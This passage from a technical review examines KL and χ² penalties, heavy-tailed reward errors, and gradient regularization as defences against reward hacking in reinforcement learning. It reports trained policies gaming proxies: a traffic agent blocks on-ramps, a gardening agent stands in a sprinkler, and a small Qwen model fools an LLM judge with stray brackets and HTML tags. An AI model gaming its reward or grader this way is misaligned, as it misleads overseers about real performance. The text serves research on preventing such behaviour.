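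A tokenwise KL penalty depends on the number of nats of divergence, not the number of tokens that diverge. They argue that the penalty encourages this collapse because changing the reasoning adds divergence at many tokens, while changing only the final answer adds it at a few. But changing the reasoning can use fewer nats. Suppose half of a base model's solutions lead to the answer 12 and half to 7, and after reasoning toward 7 it writes 12 once in a million times. The model can always answer 12 by always choosing reasoning that leads there, which uses 0.69 nats. Leaving the reasoning alone and changing only the answer uses about 6.9 nats, so the exact penalty favors changing the reasoning.

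At Ye and colleagues' coefficient of 0.005, though, even 6.9 nats would subtract only about 0.03 from the reward, which is too little to determine the outcome. Their other explanation is more convincing. The model uses the same weights for every question, so reinforcing a popular answer on one question also makes that answer more likely on others, where it then wins more votes.

Their remedy blocks updates to the answer tokens, so the reward can only reinforce reasoning. Training then stayed stable. With Qwen2.5-7B, their method averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for majority voting at its best point before collapse and 43.9% for training with the true answers. The method also changes the reward, so these scores don't isolate the effect of protecting the answer tokens.

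### Small changes in action, large changes in state

A policy can stay close to its base policy's actions at every step and still produce unusual results. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a controller that doses insulin for a simulated diabetes patient and gets a reward that puts too much weight on the price of insulin. If the controller gives slightly less insulin at each step, its actions stay close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose can end up far outside the healthy range.

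They recommend comparing policies by *occupancy measure*, the share of discounted time spent in each combination of state and action, and using χ² divergence. Let r be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward on the base policy's behavior. If we measure both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ).

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and a χ² divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² divergence of 4, the bound is negative, so the true reward could fall. For some tasks the bound is never positive, although a better policy exists.

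The experiments covered five tasks. Besides insulin, an agent controlled self-driving cars in traffic with average speed as the proxy, set lockdown rules with a proxy that ignored their political cost, and watered tomatoes in a small grid where standing in a sprinkler made every plant look watered. For a chat model, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one supplied the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs:

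| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL over actions | χ² over states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, the traffic agent learned to block highway on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but left other drivers waiting indefinitely. Either penalty prevented such disasters, but the KL penalty on actions barely improved on the base policy for the pandemic and did slightly worse for glucose. For glucose, nearly all the advantage came from measuring states, since KL over states and actions scored −48.9. Each entry uses the best coefficient for its method, which would be hard to find without observing the true reward.

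Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on the discounted average divergence between action distributions can't guarantee an improvement in true reward. A budget on the total KL over a trajectory does constrain the states an agent visits. Each state is part of the trajectory, so by data processing, the KL between the agent's and the reference policy's state distributions at any step can't exceed the total. The same bound holds when the state distributions are averaged over time.

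Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, and at each one the base policy has a 0.1% chance of making an irreversible mistake. A new policy doubles this chance to 0.2%. The probability of a mistake by the end rises from 63% to 86%. The average KL is only 0.00017 nats per step, but the total is 0.167 nats, and the KL between the distributions over final states is 0.136.

A penalty may still fail to prevent the change. If the proxy gives a reward of 1 for every step after the mistake, the new policy gains about 200 in reward. The penalty on 0.167 nats would outweigh that gain only if β were above about 1,200. A small total budget would limit the damage however large the reward, but here even 0.167 nats allows the policy to make the mistake substantially more often than the base policy, which already makes it often.

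The total KL can also greatly overstate how much the visited states change. As with the synonyms earlier, an agent that settles on one of two commands adds KL each time it chooses between them, even if both always lead to the same state.

For a model that only writes text, exactly one sequence of tokens leads to each state. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the KL over states and actions then equals the discounted sum of the per-step KLs, so measuring states adds nothing. The choice between KL and χ² still matters in principle. A χ² limit of 22,025 keeps the KL below 10 nats and limits the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 15%, whereas a 10-nat KL budget allows about 75%. In the chat experiment, however, χ² scored only 0.13 higher than KL, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between the KL runs.

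### Rare, enormous errors

All these comparisons assume that a reward can be wrong, but its errors may also be extremely large. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed but the utility is not, a policy can reach the enormous average reward we saw earlier, at almost no KL, and gain almost no utility.

In our earlier example of a heavy-tailed reward, making a reward of at least a million happen once in 100,000 responses added more than 10 to the average reward and used 0.0003 nats. If the error supplies these extreme rewards and utility is normally distributed, the same 0.0003 nats can raise average utility by at most 0.024 standard deviations.

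The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. In this example, the base policy produces a response with a reward of a million or more once in 10¹⁸ responses, so training would probably never sample such a response and reinforce it. A developer can rule out the problem by bounding the reward, but that may introduce another error. For example, a stock-trading agent with a lower limit on its reward has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if both receive the minimum reward.

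To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, the researchers used two models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that the results for Starling on random tokens were ambiguous. This is reassuring about ordinary text, but we can learn little from 16,000 samples about events rarer than one in 16,000, and a policy with a KL budget of 20 nats can make an event with a base probability of one in 485 million happen every time. The earlier search for high-scoring strings also found no enormous rewards, but it could cover only a tiny part of the possible text.

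### True reward against KL

Optimizing against a proxy reward can lower the true reward even when the proxy's errors are small. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model as the true reward and optimized against a less accurate proxy. As the KL from the base model grew, the true reward first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, they fitted the true reward with the curve d·(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL and a and b are constants. On this curve, if the true reward peaks at 4 nats, it returns to the base model's level at 16 nats.

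Kwa and colleagues prove that this decline shouldn't happen at the KL-regularized optimum if the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit. Average utility then grows without bound as β approaches zero. They suspect that the errors in Gao and colleagues' proxies depended on utility. For instance, a proxy might score very good and very bad responses accurately but make large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores would then go mostly to mediocre responses, so selecting for high scores couldn't produce excellent work. The 2022 reward models may also have had heavy-tailed errors.

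More recent experiments suggest that the KL from the original model doesn't fully predict when the true reward will fall. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts and plotted the true score against KL. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, regularly resetting the reference model gave better results than any fixed β. In their main comparison, the model trained with resets beat reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the one trained with a fixed reference model. At the exact optimum, resetting the reference is equivalent to lowering β, but lowering β didn't match these results, so the training path also mattered. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did about equally well with or without resets.

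Ackermann and colleagues propose that models exploit sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change in the weights would lose much of the gain. They trained a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics with another language model as judge. It learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and new HTML tags, and the size of the gradient rose as its true accuracy fell. They then penalized the size of the gradient directly instead of the KL. The table shows accuracy on test problems:

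| Grader and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rules, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty prevented a collapse for the larger model with a fallible judge, but it lowered the smaller model's accuracy when the grader followed fixed rules. The gradient penalty performed best in all four cases, though it could still miss a broad region where the proxy is wrong. Its supporting theory assumes continuous actions, whereas tokens are discrete, and the experiments used models of at most 3 billion parameters.

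Evidence that KL predicts forgetting is weaker. When Huan and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning, the method that moved the model further in KL also did more damage to its other abilities. But the two methods differ in more than their KL, so the comparison doesn't establish how much a model will forget at a given total KL. A more informative test would use one training method, stop runs at several KL totals, and measure the lost abilities at each.
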